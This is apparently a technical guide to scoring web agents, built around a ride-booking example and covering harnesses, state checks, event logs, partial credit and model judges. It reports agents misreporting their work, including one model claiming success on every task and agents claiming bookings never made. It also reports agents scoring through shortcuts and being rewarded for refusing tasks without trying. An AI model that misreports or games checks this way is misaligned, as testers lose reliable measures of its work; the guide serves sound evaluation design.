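Chen and colleagues also check that the agent itself produced the refusal. In one of their experiments, the harness (the software around the model) wrote the refusals, and a simple check still gave the agent credit for 53 of the 64 tasks. A ride test would make the same error if its harness automatically filed "infeasible" whenever the agent ran out of steps.

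Including impossible tasks can reward an agent for refusing tasks without trying them. *CURA* (2026) reports results on 361 computer tasks, 27 of them impossible by design. An agent that immediately refused every task would score 7.5% if the judge ignored its reasons. If half the tasks were impossible, it would score 50%.

Developers can also create this laziness by accident. Chen and colleagues searched for changes to an agent's prompts and control software that would make it refuse blocked tasks correctly. On new tasks in a simulated shop, the version chosen only for its refusals did no better on blocked tasks than before, at 25.0%, while its success on possible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A version chosen for both its refusals and its success on possible tasks still completed 59.4% of the 32 possible tasks and refused none of them. Each task was attempted only once, so small differences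 mean little, but the first version's drop was ten tasks out of 32.

The remedy is to pair each impossible task with a nearly identical possible one and report the two success rates separately. A lazy agent then scores 0% on the ride with all four cars, even if it does well on the ride with two.

### The harness loop

Much of a harness is the same for every website, so researchers share the code. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes BrowserGym, a common interface between agents and web tests. It lets a tester run the same agent on MiniWoB, WebArena and several other benchmarks without rewriting the agent. Garg and colleagues built REAL on the same interface.

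To add a task, the tester writes two functions. `setup()` brings the browser to the starting page and returns the goal. `validate()` runs after every action and returns a reward, a flag that shows whether the attempt is over, and an optional reply to the agent.

`validate()` runs after every action, so the tester has to choose carefully when it should end the attempt. If it stops as soon as an XL booking appears, the agent can't report the fare, and the test would miss a double booking. If it stops at the agent's first message, as in the sample task from Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, then a progress update such as "I'm comparing the cars now" ends the attempt. The prompt should tell the agent which message or action signals that it has finished.

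A complete attempt at the ride goes through seven steps.

1. **Reset.** The harness restores the starting data. On Udriver, a new browser is enough. WebArena's shared servers need a full reset, and some tasks would spoil the data for others, so BrowserGym's companion tool AgentLab can run only two to four of them at once. On a site without this problem, a laptop can run up to 20.
2. **Launch.** The harness opens the browser, applies the settings and checks that the starting page has loaded with no upcoming trips. If this check fails, the agent is not to blame.
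3. **Hand over.** The agent receives the goal, the list of permitted actions and its first view of the page.
4. **Record.** The harness saves each observation, action and error. If the agent clicks a button that is hidden behind the list of address suggestions, BrowserGym includes the browser's error message in the next observation, so the agent can correct itself.
5. **Detect the stop.** The attempt ends with a completion signal, a limit or a crash. Rules for stopping a stuck agent can misfire. One such rule in *WebFovea* ended an attempt while the agent was reading a long table, so the developers changed it to require that the page had also stopped changing.
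6. **Capture the state and the answer.** The harness must do this before closing the browser, because Udriver keeps its bookings there. If the agent pressed the request button with its last permitted step, the harness should also give the site a few seconds to save the booking.
7. **Score.** The scoring code compares the record and the answer with the task file. The harness should label crashes separately, so that nobody mistakes them for wrong bookings.

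### Three ways to connect an agent

In the hand-over step, the harness has to give the agent some control of the browser. REAL offers three ways to do this.

| Connection | What the agent can see | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright commands | Screenshots, the DOM or the accessibility tree, as the tester chooses | Click, type, scroll, drag and upload files |
| Chrome DevTools Protocol | Everything in the live browser session | All of this, plus run code in the page, change its contents and intercept network traffic |
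| An outside system that takes over the browser | Whatever that system reads from the browser | Whatever that system allows |

Playwright is a programming library for controlling browsers. The agent uses Playwright's commands to select the XL much as a passenger would, by clicking element 214. With the DevTools Protocol, it could read the fares from the network traffic without looking at the page, or change the traffic before it reaches the site.

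The tester needs to give the agent a fixed list of permitted actions, because using Playwright does not by itself restrict the agent to what a passenger could do. REAL's toolkit can give the agent the Playwright browser object, which lets it run its own code, and BrowserGym's most basic form of action is arbitrary Python. To enforce such a list, BrowserGym has a function that translates each permitted action into safe code and returns an error for anything else.

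An early version of *WebFovea* shows how much this list can matter. It let the agent open any web address. The developers audited 70 tasks on live websites and found that 58% of the agent's correct answers came from shortcuts such as querying a site's data directly. They then removed the action that let it open any address. A score from the early version would not have reliably shown whether the agent could use the pages.

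The outside connection is for agents, often commercial ones, that come with their own control software. The harness provides an address that the agent's software uses to connect to the browser. AGI's examples include one for Amazon's Nova Act. The tester can still read the bookings and the final answer, but may not see the prompts or the model's replies. Prime Intellect, which makes software for training agents, avoids this problem by sending the agent's model requests through its own server, which records them. That works only if the tester can redirect those requests, which the owner of a closed service may not allow.

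### Choices that change the score without changing the model

The same model can get different success rates on the same ride request, depending on the agent it runs in. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks, compared several agents on 102 tasks. GPT-5 scored 50.0% with the standard BrowserGym agent and 19.6% with a variant called BrowserGym Code, so reporting either figure as "GPT-5's score" would have been misleading.

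One of these choices is the type of observation. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a flight-booking page with a privacy pop-up. An agent working from screenshots detected the pop-up but clicked in the wrong place. With the accessibility tree, the agent did not detect that the pop-up was blocking the page and tried to use the form behind it. In tests on business software, *EntWorld* (2026) got the best results by giving agents both screenshots and the accessibility tree.

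More information doesn't always help. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that stronger models did better with a page's full HTML code than with the accessibility tree, while weaker ones often did worse. The HTML can also exceed a million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), so the agent's software may have to shorten it. If the software cuts from the bottom of the page, it could remove the XL from the list of cars.

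Step limits need to fit the task. BrowserGym's suggested limits are 10 steps for MiniWoB, 30 for WebArena and 50 for the longer tasks in WorkArena, a benchmark of office work. In *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested took an average of 81 steps on long tasks that span several live websites. A 25-step limit would have made most of those tasks impossible, but it is nearly twice the number of steps needed to book the ride.

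The prompts and other software around the model can matter as much as the model itself. (Researchers often call this software a harness too, although it is part of the agent being tested.) In a programming example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a benchmark with one set of software and 55.4% with another. Scores also vary between runs of the same setup. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), also about programming, found real differences for particular pairs of model and software, but software that helped one model could hurt another. It recommends comparing any difference between sets of software with the difference between plain reruns, so a tester who changes the ride agent's prompt should also rerun the old one.

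Some retries are harmless, but others inflate the score. *WebFovea* retries a call to the model up to six times after a connection error, because such errors had previously ended 4 of 305 attempts before the first step. AgentLab relaunches a whole task up to three times after a system failure. Relaunching is fair if the server went down, as long as the harness resets the site first. Otherwise, a booking left over from the interrupted attempt will look like a duplicate. Relaunching because the agent wrongly booked the Comfort would give it extra chances, so the result would no longer be a single-attempt success rate.

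Testers using REAL can easily lose track of which version of the task set they ran, because the toolkit defaults to v1 and the leaderboard stores results under short names, such as "omnizon-1", that omit the version. The toolkit also reuses saved results by default, so a tester who has just fixed the ride request should force a fresh run to avoid getting the old result.

### What to log

Someone may later find a mistake in the scoring code or doubt a verdict. To judge the attempt again without repeating it, they need a record of:

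- the goal as the agent received it, the task version, the site's settings and its starting data
- every observation in the form the model received, with screenshots from before and after each action
- every action, with its time and any error
- the site's stored data at the end, and the network traffic
- the final answer, word for word, and the reason the attempt stopped
- the model's name, prompts and settings, and any retries
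- the versions of the agent's software, the browser, the benchmark and the scoring code

The date matters even when the model's name stays the same, because companies can update a commercial model without announcing it, as Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn.

Saving several kinds of evidence also helps the tester when a judge accepts only one kind. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* describes an agent that was asked to create a forum post and did so through the site's programming interface. *WebArena-Verified* checks for a browser request that this method didn't produce, so the check could not detect the success.

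When the evidence conflicted, the reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) gave priority to the site's stored data, followed by the screenshots, the results of the agent's actions and its final answer. They ranked the agent's own notes last and never let them override the other evidence.

If a tester has a complete list of the actions in an attempt, repeating them can sometimes recover missing evidence. AgentLab includes an agent that repeats the actions of an earlier attempt. On a replica site with fixed data, a tester who forgot to save the final record could use this agent to recreate the booking, but on Uber's live site the agent would order another car.

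## Checking success from what the website recorded

A state check is code that compares the data a site has stored after an attempt with what it should have stored. It always gives the same verdict on the same data, and the verdict doesn't depend on whether the agent says it succeeded. But it tests only the conditions that someone wrote down, so a forgotten or badly worded condition leads to wrong verdicts.

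### REAL's reward rules

Garg and colleagues use a different rule for each kind of task. If the task changes something on the site, their code compares the browser's localStorage before and after the attempt. Call the starting data $s_0$, the final data $s_T$ and the difference between them $\Delta$, which lists everything the attempt added, removed or changed. The task comes with $n$ conditions. Each gives a key $k_i$, which is a field in the difference, and the value $v_i$ that the field should have. The reward for the action is

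$$r_A = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta[k_i] = v_i \text{ for every } i \text{ from 1 to } n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every match has to be exact. An attempt that meets nine conditions out of ten scores 0.

If the task requires the agent to report information, a language model checks the agent's final message against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that task. The reward $r_R$ is 1 if the model judges the answer correct. The ride request requires both an action and an answer, a type REAL calls `retrieval-action`, so its reward is $r = r_A \times r_R$.

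Because the code looks at the difference, the tester lists only what should have changed and doesn't have to describe the rest of the site's data, such as the price list or the passenger's saved card. The drawback is that a change no condition covers doesn't affect the score.

Later results on the benchmark from Garg and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice with thinking turned on, at 41% and 72%. Some agents have no result for some tasks, so the two entries may cover different tasks.

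### The ride request, worked through

Suppose a ride site stores the passenger's data as follows. The field names are invented.

```
BEFORE
upcomingTrips:    none
savedCard:        Visa ending 4242
recentPlaces:     none

AFTER
upcomingTrips:
  trip 1
    status:       scheduled
    car:          XL
    pickup:       100 Market Street
    destination:  San Francisco Airport
    pickupTime:   2026-03-04 08:30
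    fare:         57
savedCard:        Visa ending 4242
recentPlaces:     100 Market Street, San Francisco Airport
```

The difference consists of one new trip and two recent places. The card is the same before and after, so it doesn't appear. The tester could write these conditions:

```
1  active trips added    exactly 1
2  car                   XL
3  pickup                100 Market Street
4  destination           San Francisco Airport
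5  pickupTime            2026-03-04 08:30
6  fare                  57
```

Conditions 2 to 6 apply to the first trip added. The only criterion in the answer's rubric is that the message gives the fare as $57. The five endings then score as follows.

| Ending | Conditions that fail | $r_A$ | $r_R$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct booking | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong car | Car and fare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
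| Correct car, booked twice | Number of trips | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No confirmation, success claimed | All six | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct booking, wrong fare reported | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All five scores are right. When the agent booked nothing, its message still got $r_R = 1$ because it gave the correct fare and the judge doesn't see the stored data. If the tester had set up the ride request as a task that only asks for information, this attempt would have passed.

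The missing booking can also break the scoring code. A script that looks up the first trip's car without checking that a trip exists will crash. The harness might then classify the attempt as a system failure and rerun it. The code should treat a missing field as a failed condition.

When the task is impossible, the only condition checked against the website's record is that no active trips were added. An agent that does nothing meets this condition, so the verdict depends entirely on the reason the agent gives in its message.

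### A correct booking that fails

Suppose the agent books the ride correctly and enters the address by picking "100 Market St, San Francisco, CA" from the site's list of suggestions. The site stores that text, but condition 3 requires "100 Market Street", so the harness scores a good booking as a failure.

One fix is to normalise the stored and expected values, which means converting them to a common form before comparing them. For an address, the code can ignore capitals and expand "St" to "Street". This doesn't help when two names have little in common, such as "SFO" and "San Francisco International Airport". In that case the tester can list several accepted answers.

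Checking the pickup is simpler still if the site stores something more exact than text. Programs that request rides from Uber can give the pickup as an address, coordinates or a place from Uber's own list. If a replica stored coordinates, the tester could accept any pickup within, say, 50 metres of the right door, however the agent spelled the address.

A check on the recorded pickup time needs to use the pickup location's time zone. Uber stores a scheduled pickup as the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970. For 8:30 a.m. on 4 March 2026 in San Francisco, that is 1772641800000. A tester in London who converts "8:30" without setting the time zone gets 1772613000000, which is 12:30 a.m. in San Francisco. The check would then reject every correct booking.

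| Value | What a correct booking might store | Repair | What the check must still reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup | "100 Market St, San Francisco, CA" | Expand abbreviations, then compare number, street and city | 100 Market Street in another city |
| Destination | "SFO" | A set of accepted names | Oakland Airport |
| Pickup time | 1772641800000 | Convert to the date and time in San Francisco | 8:30 in the evening |
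| Fare | "$57.00" | Convert to a number and a currency | $157 |

The last column matters because every repair makes the check less strict. For example, if the code drops everything after the street name to make the addresses match, it will accept a pickup in the wrong city.

### A wrong booking that passes

A check without condition 1 would accept the double booking, and so would a check that counts only XL trips. Suppose the agent books the Comfort, finds that it seats four, books the XL and does not cancel the Comfort. Two cars will arrive and the passenger will pay $103, but the XL-only check will pass because the record contains exactly one XL, for the right time and at the right fare.

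Counting all active trips catches this. It also accepts an agent that cancels the Comfort before booking the XL, since only one active trip remains. That seems right for this task, because the passenger gets the ride they asked for. If the site charged for cancellations, the tester could add a condition that no cancelled trip appears in the difference.

An agent can also damage data that has nothing to do with the new ride. It might change the saved card, or edit an existing trip instead of creating a new one and so lose the passenger's ride for Friday. The tester needs conditions on what must not change:

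```
7  trips that existed before     unchanged
8  all other stored data         unchanged, except recentPlaces
```

Condition 8 needs its exception because the site saves recent places during every normal booking, and the check would otherwise fail every agent. To find which exceptions the check needs for a site, the tester can book the ride by hand in several ways, such as by searching for a wrong address first, and see what else changes.

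Condition 7 can't fail if the passenger starts with no trips, as in the task file above. The starting data should include a trip that a careless agent could damage, such as a ride on Friday evening.

### Testing the conditions

Before using the conditions, the tester can try them on made-up records. The tester starts with a correct record and changes one value at a time, such as the ride type from XL to Comfort, the time from morning to evening, or the number of trips from one to two. Each altered record should fail. Then the tester tries several correct records with different spellings, which should all pass. This takes minutes because it doesn't require an agent.

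Real attempts will still reveal mistakes that the tester didn't think of. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find them. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with checking code written by AI agents. To test that code, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and had a language model use the record of each attempt to judge each criterion separately. The model's verdict differed from the code's on at least one criterion in 159 tasks, and the code was at fault in 76 of them. An automatic repair loop fixed 68 of those 76 within three rounds.

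After the repairs, the code agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 attempts (94.1%), up from 85.2%. A model judge that read the screenshots agreed with people on 95. Wei and colleagues explain that many mistakes in desktop software are too small to see, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones. The comparison slightly favours code because the benchmark leaves out 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check, such as one where an arrow in a diagram had to connect two particular boxes. A ride booking has few such visual requirements, since its car, time and fare are all fields in a record.

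### WebArena's checks and how ServiceNow repaired them

WebArena has three kinds of checks. String checks compare the agent's answer with a stored answer, using the matching rules described earlier. URL checks compare the address of the page where the agent stopped with the expected address. Program checks run code that looks for required content on a page or in the site's data, such as the items in a new order. A tester applying this approach to the ride request would use a string check for the fare and a program check for the trip.

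A URL check would be a poor way to confirm a ride booking. An agent could reach the expected URL by opening the page of upcoming trips without booking anything. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* describes this error in WebArena, where the original check passed an agent that opened the correct page but never reported the data it was asked to find.

ServiceNow audited all 812 WebArena tasks. Its researchers corrected checks that didn't match their tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and added checks of the stored data for tasks that change something. They also replaced the rule that accepts any answer containing the expected text. The new rule converts dates, amounts of money, web addresses and other common types of data to a standard form before comparing the agent's answer with the expected one. In a task about monthly order counts, for example, an agent may answer "Jan", "Feb"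 and "March", and the code converts all three to full month names.

The changes reduced false negatives by about 11% on the one agent for which the researchers report the effect. That is a useful gain, but it doesn't show how many false positives the old checks produced or whether the changes would help other agents as much.

The revised benchmark has the agent fill in a short form instead of using a language model to judge its answers. The agent marks whether it retrieved data, changed something or only navigated, and whether it succeeded. If it failed, it picks a reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied". The old benchmark accepted a single "N/A" answer for every impossible task, so an agent could get credit without identifying why the task was impossible.

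The ride request doesn't fit this format well. The field for reported data is empty unless the agent says its task was to retrieve data, but the ride request asks the agent to change something and then report a fare. A tester who adopts the format would have to allow data for both kinds of task or split the request in two.

ServiceNow scores an attempt from saved network traffic, which includes the address of each request and the server's response. This method keeps working when someone redesigns the page, because it doesn't depend on where a button is. It wouldn't suit a site like Udriver, which stores its bookings in the browser. A booking there may not send any request to a server, so the tester has to read the browser's storage instead.

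The evaluation code also saves each answer before and after conversion, so a tester can see whether the conversion caused a wrong verdict. Each result includes checksums, short codes that change if anyone edits the tasks or the scoring code. A reader can compare them to tell whether two scores come from the same version of the test.

WebArena-Verified has a smaller "Hard" set, which comes in two versions. ServiceNow's conference abstract lists 137 tasks, which cuts the cost of a run by 83%, while the documentation lists 258. A score on "WebArena-Verified Hard" should therefore be reported with the number of tasks.

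### Checking events instead of the final record

Some tasks leave nothing in the stored data. If a user asks only to see the available cars for 8:30, the website may store nothing whether the agent succeeds or fails. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the page write a log. Its six mock sites, which include sites for rail tickets and hotels, record an event with a name and a set of values each time the agent does something meaningful, such as choosing a date. The scoring code then looks for the events that the task requires.

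Their task closest to the ride request is buying one economy train ticket from Moscow to St. Petersburg. It has seven conditions: the two cities, the date, the train, the tariff, adding the ticket to the basket and a successful payment. An agent that meets the other six conditions but chooses the wrong tariff scores 0.

The ride request could use a log like this:

```
choose_pickup         place: 100 Market Street, San Francisco
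choose_destination    place: San Francisco Airport
choose_time           time: 2026-03-04 08:30
choose_car            car: XL
request_ride          result: success
```

An agent can meet these conditions and still fail the task in two ways. By default, a condition in *WebPageBench* holds if any matching event occurred during the attempt. An agent could choose the XL, then switch to the Comfort and request that, and the log would still contain an event for choosing the XL. The tester can fix this by including the car in the `request_ride` event. A double booking also meets the condition, because it produces two successful requests and the condition requires only one. Emelyanov and colleagues handle a similar problem with shopping baskets by recording the total quantity in each event and checking the last event. A ride site could record the number of active trips in the same way.

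Conditions in *WebPageBench* also ignore the order of events in the log, so they can't test whether an agent checked the fare before requesting the ride. For a booking, the final record is usually better evidence than the log, but the log is useful for steps that the record doesn't show.

### What agents claimed and what the log confirmed

Emelyanov and colleagues recorded each agent's completion signal separately from the verdict. They ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent software once on 152 tasks. In the table, "claimed" is the share of tasks that the agent declared finished, and "confirmed" is the share in which the log met every condition.

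| Model and agent software | Claimed | Confirmed | Claimed and confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna with OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna with OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash with OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% | 45.4% |
| Fara-1.5-27B with its own software | 62.5% | 62.5% | 55.3% |

When GPT-5.6-luna ran in OpenManus, it reported success on every task, overstating its success rate by 41 percentage points. In OpenHands, the same model's reports were nearly accurate overall. How readily an agent reports success therefore depends on both the model and the software that runs it.

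Gemini-3.8-flash made the opposite error, giving no completion signal in 18 of the 87 tasks it completed. A harness that scores a task only after receiving the signal would count those 18 as failures.

A tester should compare an agent's reports of success with the verdicts task by task, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Fara-1.5-27B reported success on 62.5% of tasks and completed 62.5%, but it reported success on 11 tasks it had failed and gave no signal on 11 tasks it had completed.

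### Changing the page without changing the check

Because the conditions refer to events, Emelyanov and colleagues can change how a page works without changing the scoring code. Their sites offer six ways to enter a date, including pop-up calendars and a plain text box, and each records the same event. They made 87 variants of 25 tasks, and 82 of them change exactly one thing. The request and the conditions stay the same, so if an agent does worse on the variants, the changed page is the likely cause.

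The released results don't yet show how much such changes matter. The researchers built the variants and defined the measure as the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on their variants, but they published only a combined score for all 152 tasks. The method would suit the ride request because agents often get stuck in Udriver's scheduling menu. A tester could replace the menu with a text box and see whether the same agent then books the ride.

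### Recording every state along the way

An event log shows what the agent did. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built 10 websites, with 1,800 tasks, that also record what the agent has seen. Each site runs on a simplified model of itself that tracks the current page, the active filters and the facts the site has shown the agent about each item. When the agent clicks, the model updates first and the site redraws the page from it, so the record of states is exact and nobody has to label the attempts by hand.

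With this record, the researchers can split a success rate into two parts, which a developer would improve in different ways. Exploration succeeds if the correct item was the last one whose details the agent opened before its final action. Execution is the share of those attempts in which the agent then completed the task. Three small agents had similar overall success rates, between 34.4% and 37.1%. But UI-TARS-1.5-7B found the right item in 49.2% of tasks and completed 73.9% of those, while GUI-Owl-1.5-8B found it in 43.3% and completed 78.6%. In the ride task, an agent like UI-TARS would find the XL more often than one like GUI-Owl, but would be less likely to finish the booking after finding it.

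An agent can fail on exploration, as defined here, even when it books the right ride. For example, it might open the details of the XL, open those of the Black SUV to compare, and then book the XL from the list. Exploration counts as a failure because the last item it opened was the SUV. Testers should therefore use these figures as clues to why agents fail, and use the final record to judge whether they succeeded.

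Chung and colleagues also control how hard the right item is to find. They add decoys that look correct in the list and can be ruled out only from their detail pages. On the ride site, the Comfort would be a decoy if the list showed prices but not seats. When the number of decoys rose from one to three, the two strongest agents lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the other four lost between 26% and 49%. A ride test that shows the number of seats in the list may therefore hide large differences between agents.

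The researchers find the step where an attempt went wrong by comparing it with a successful attempt at the same task and looking for the last state both reached. If the successful agent then opened the details of the XL ride and the failed agent requested the Comfort ride, the failed agent committed too early. Agents usually made this kind of error because they skipped a detail page or didn't look at other pages.

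All of this requires a site built around such a model from the start. Adding the model to an existing replica would probably mean rewriting most of the site, whereas adding a few events to the log is a small job. The extra work isn't worth it for a tester who only needs to know whether the agent booked the ride. It makes more sense for a team that is trying to improve an agent and has run out of obvious explanations for its failures.

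### When partial credit misleads

Like *WebShop*, Wei and colleagues give partial credit. Their reward is the number of checks that pass divided by the total number of checks:

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The tasks average 6.9 checks each. GPT-5.4 fully completed 68.3% of them but had an average reward of 88.4%, so its failed attempts must have earned about 63% of the credit on average. The same calculation gives about 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fully completed 64.4% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 therefore tended to get much closer to completing the tasks it failed, which the success rates alone don't show.

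Partial credit can also change the ranking. Gemini 3 Flash fully completed more tasks than EvoCUA-8B (16.4% vs. 10.9%), but its average reward was slightly lower (37.0% vs. 38.1%).

For the ride request, partial credit gives strange results. The table uses the eight conditions above plus the check of the reported fare.

| Ending | Checks passed | Partial credit | Right score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct booking | 9 of 9 | 100% | 1 |
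| Wrong car | 6 of 9 | 67% | 0 |
| Correct car, booked twice | 8 of 9 | 89% | 0 |
| No confirmation, success claimed | 3 of 9 | 33% | 0 |
| Correct booking, wrong fare reported | 8 of 9 | 89% | 0 |

The average score is 76%, although only one attempt in five did what the passenger asked. An agent that does nothing scores 22%, because it leaves the existing trips and the card unchanged.

The amount of credit also depends on how the tester writes the conditions. If the tester splits the pickup address into a number, a street and a city, the task has 11 checks, and the same booking of the wrong car scores 73% instead of 67%, even though the car is still too small for five people.

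Partial credit works best when each part of a task is useful without the others. If a user asks for three rides for three different guests and the agent books two correctly, two guests can get to the airport. The tester could give one third of the credit for each ride that meets all of its conditions. For a single ride, the score should be 0 or 1, and the tester should record the failed conditions with it to help whoever fixes the agent.

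## Checking success with a model that reads the attempt

A state check needs access to the site's stored data and a correct result that someone can write down in advance. A tester who runs the ride request on Uber's live site has neither. The tester can still give the trajectory to a model judge, a language model that reads it and decides whether the agent completed the task.

Model judges are useful on replicas too, because some tasks have too many acceptable outcomes for a list of conditions to cover. Many bookings could satisfy a request for "a hotel near the airport that would suit my parents", and a good answer to how the four cars differ can take many forms. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected 643 tasks on 15 live websites for *WebVoyager* and could list all the correct answers for only 22.3% of them. The other tasks were open-ended, had too many correct answers to list, or depended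 on changing information such as flight prices.

### The WebVoyager judge: screenshots and the final message

The judge that He and colleagues built for these tasks works in a single step. They gave the task, the agent's final message and the last few screenshots to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and asked it whether the agent had succeeded. They then compared its verdicts with human verdicts on 300 tasks.

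| Screenshots the judge received | Agreement with people | Success rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The last one | 75.3% | 47.7% |
| The last two | 79.7% | 55.3% |
| The last three | 81.3% | 54.3% |
| All of them | 85.3% | 58.3% |

For the ride request, the last screenshot might show only a confirmation for an XL at $57. To check that the XL was the cheapest car with five seats, the judge also needs the earlier screenshot that listed all four cars.

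A model used as a judge can also favour agents built on that same model. He et al. ran their agent with three models and had each model judge all the results. Every model gave its highest success rate to the agent that used it. Claude 3 Opus passed 61.6% of its own attempts, while GPT-4V passed 52.8% of them and GPT-4o passed 55.4%. A tester comparing ride agents built on different models should therefore not use one of those models as the only judge.

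### Inflated scores and the WebJudge design

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90% on the WebVoyager tasks. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to distrust these figures. Many tasks were easy. A simple agent that typed a query into Google and clicked on a result solved 51 of a sample of 100. The judge also tended to accept false final messages. In one attempt, an agent called Browser Use had to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and its final message presented cars in Wisconsin and California as nearby.

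Xue and colleagues built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people score six agents. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four, including Browser Use, completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. Newer agents have since replaced all six, but the size of the drop is still a reason to be cautious about reported success rates. The drop doesn't show how much of the inflation came from the judge, because the tasks changed too.

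The same researchers designed a new judge, WebJudge, which works in three steps.

1. **List the key points.** A model reads only the task and lists its explicit requirements. For the ride request, these are the pickup, the destination, the time, the five seats, the lowest price and the report of the fare.
2. **Select the screenshots.** The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
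3. **Give a verdict.** The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and answers "success" or "failure".

The selection step matters most in long attempts. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots, and the WebVoyager judge became less accurate as attempts grew longer, while WebJudge still agreed well with people after 80 steps. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge matched human verdicts on an average of 85.7% of attempts, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge. The WebVoyager judge had reached 85.3% when He and colleagues tested it on their own tasks, so a judge's accuracy on one set of tasks and agents may not carry over to another.

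WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final message, because false messages had misled the earlier judge. That works when the result is visible on the page, but the passenger also asked to be told the fare. If the agent books the XL and reports a fare of $46, WebJudge doesn't receive that report unless the message happens to appear in the list of actions.

The word "cheapest" can also cause errors, because WebJudge's instructions require the agent to satisfy words like this with the site's sort function. A list of four cars doesn't need sorting, and the site may not offer the option. The instructions written for Online-Mind2Web make an exception if the page already shows every available item, but the general-purpose version doesn't, so a judge using it for the ride request could mark correct bookings as failures. The tester should check the judge's prompt against the task before running any attempts.

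### The Universal Verifier, step by step

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate judge from Microsoft Research called the Universal Verifier. Unlike WebJudge, it reads the agent's final message, but treats the message as a claim to check.

1. **Write the rubric.** A model turns the request into a list of criteria with points, without seeing the attempt. In an early version, one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
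2. **Score the text.** The model scores the rubric using only the agent's actions and statements.
3. **Match screenshots to criteria.** The model rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. The page listing the cars would go with the choice of car, and the confirmation page with the booking.
4. **Examine the evidence.** The model notes what the selected screenshots show, works out which conditional criteria apply, and corrects any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be wrong.
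5. **Rescore.** The model scores the rubric again with the screenshots, which override the agent's statements. A difference between the two scores can expose a false claim.
6. **Search for side effects.** The model looks for anything the agent bought, added or changed without being asked.
7. **Decide the outcome.** The model decides whether the agent achieved what the user wanted.
8. **Diagnose the failures.** The model classifies each mistake and identifies the step where it happened.

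The rescoring step can catch errors that a person might overlook. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the paper's abstract, which the agent had opened, gave the figure as 2.8%. The verifier also fails agents that answer without checking enough, such as one that names the top hockey team in a conference after looking at only one of its two divisions.

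All this requires many more model calls than the WebVoyager judge, which needs one. Rosset and colleagues count 65 for a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although many of them can run at the same time.

### Process and outcome scores for the ride

The Universal Verifier gives each attempt two scores. The process score is the number of points the agent earned divided by the number available:

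$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points available}_i}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. If the user adds "and if no car seats five, tell me", the criterion for telling the user applies only when no car seats five. Otherwise it is left out of both sums and doesn't affect the score.

The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise. Rosset and colleagues assume that users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty they didn't want. They also assume that someone who wants a table at a restaurant doesn't mind which booking site the agent uses, unless the request names one. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can use Uber should therefore name Uber in the request, or the judge may accept a car from another company.

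Suppose the verifier writes a rubric with five criteria for the ride request. The rubric can't mention the XL, because the verifier has read only the request.

In one attempt, the passenger isn't logged in. The agent enters the route and time, chooses the XL and presses the request button, and the site asks for a password. The agent doesn't have one, so it stops, explains the problem and says the quoted fare is $57. In another attempt, the agent books the XL and correctly reports the $57 fare, but also ticks a box that adds $4 of trip insurance.

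| Criterion | Points available | Login wall | XL plus insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the pickup and destination | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set the pickup for 8:30 tomorrow morning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choose the cheapest car that seats five | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Request the ride | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Report the fare | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buy nothing else (added by the side-effect search) | 2 | Not added | 0 |
| **Process score** | | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
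| **Outcome score** | | 0 | 0 |

The blocked agent earns full points for requesting the ride because it couldn't get past the login page and told the user so. It would have lost points if it had falsely claimed that the ride was booked. The outcome score is still 0 because no ride was booked.

The other agent loses two points for the insurance, and would lose more for a more serious side effect. Its outcome is 0 because the passenger paid for something they didn't ask for.

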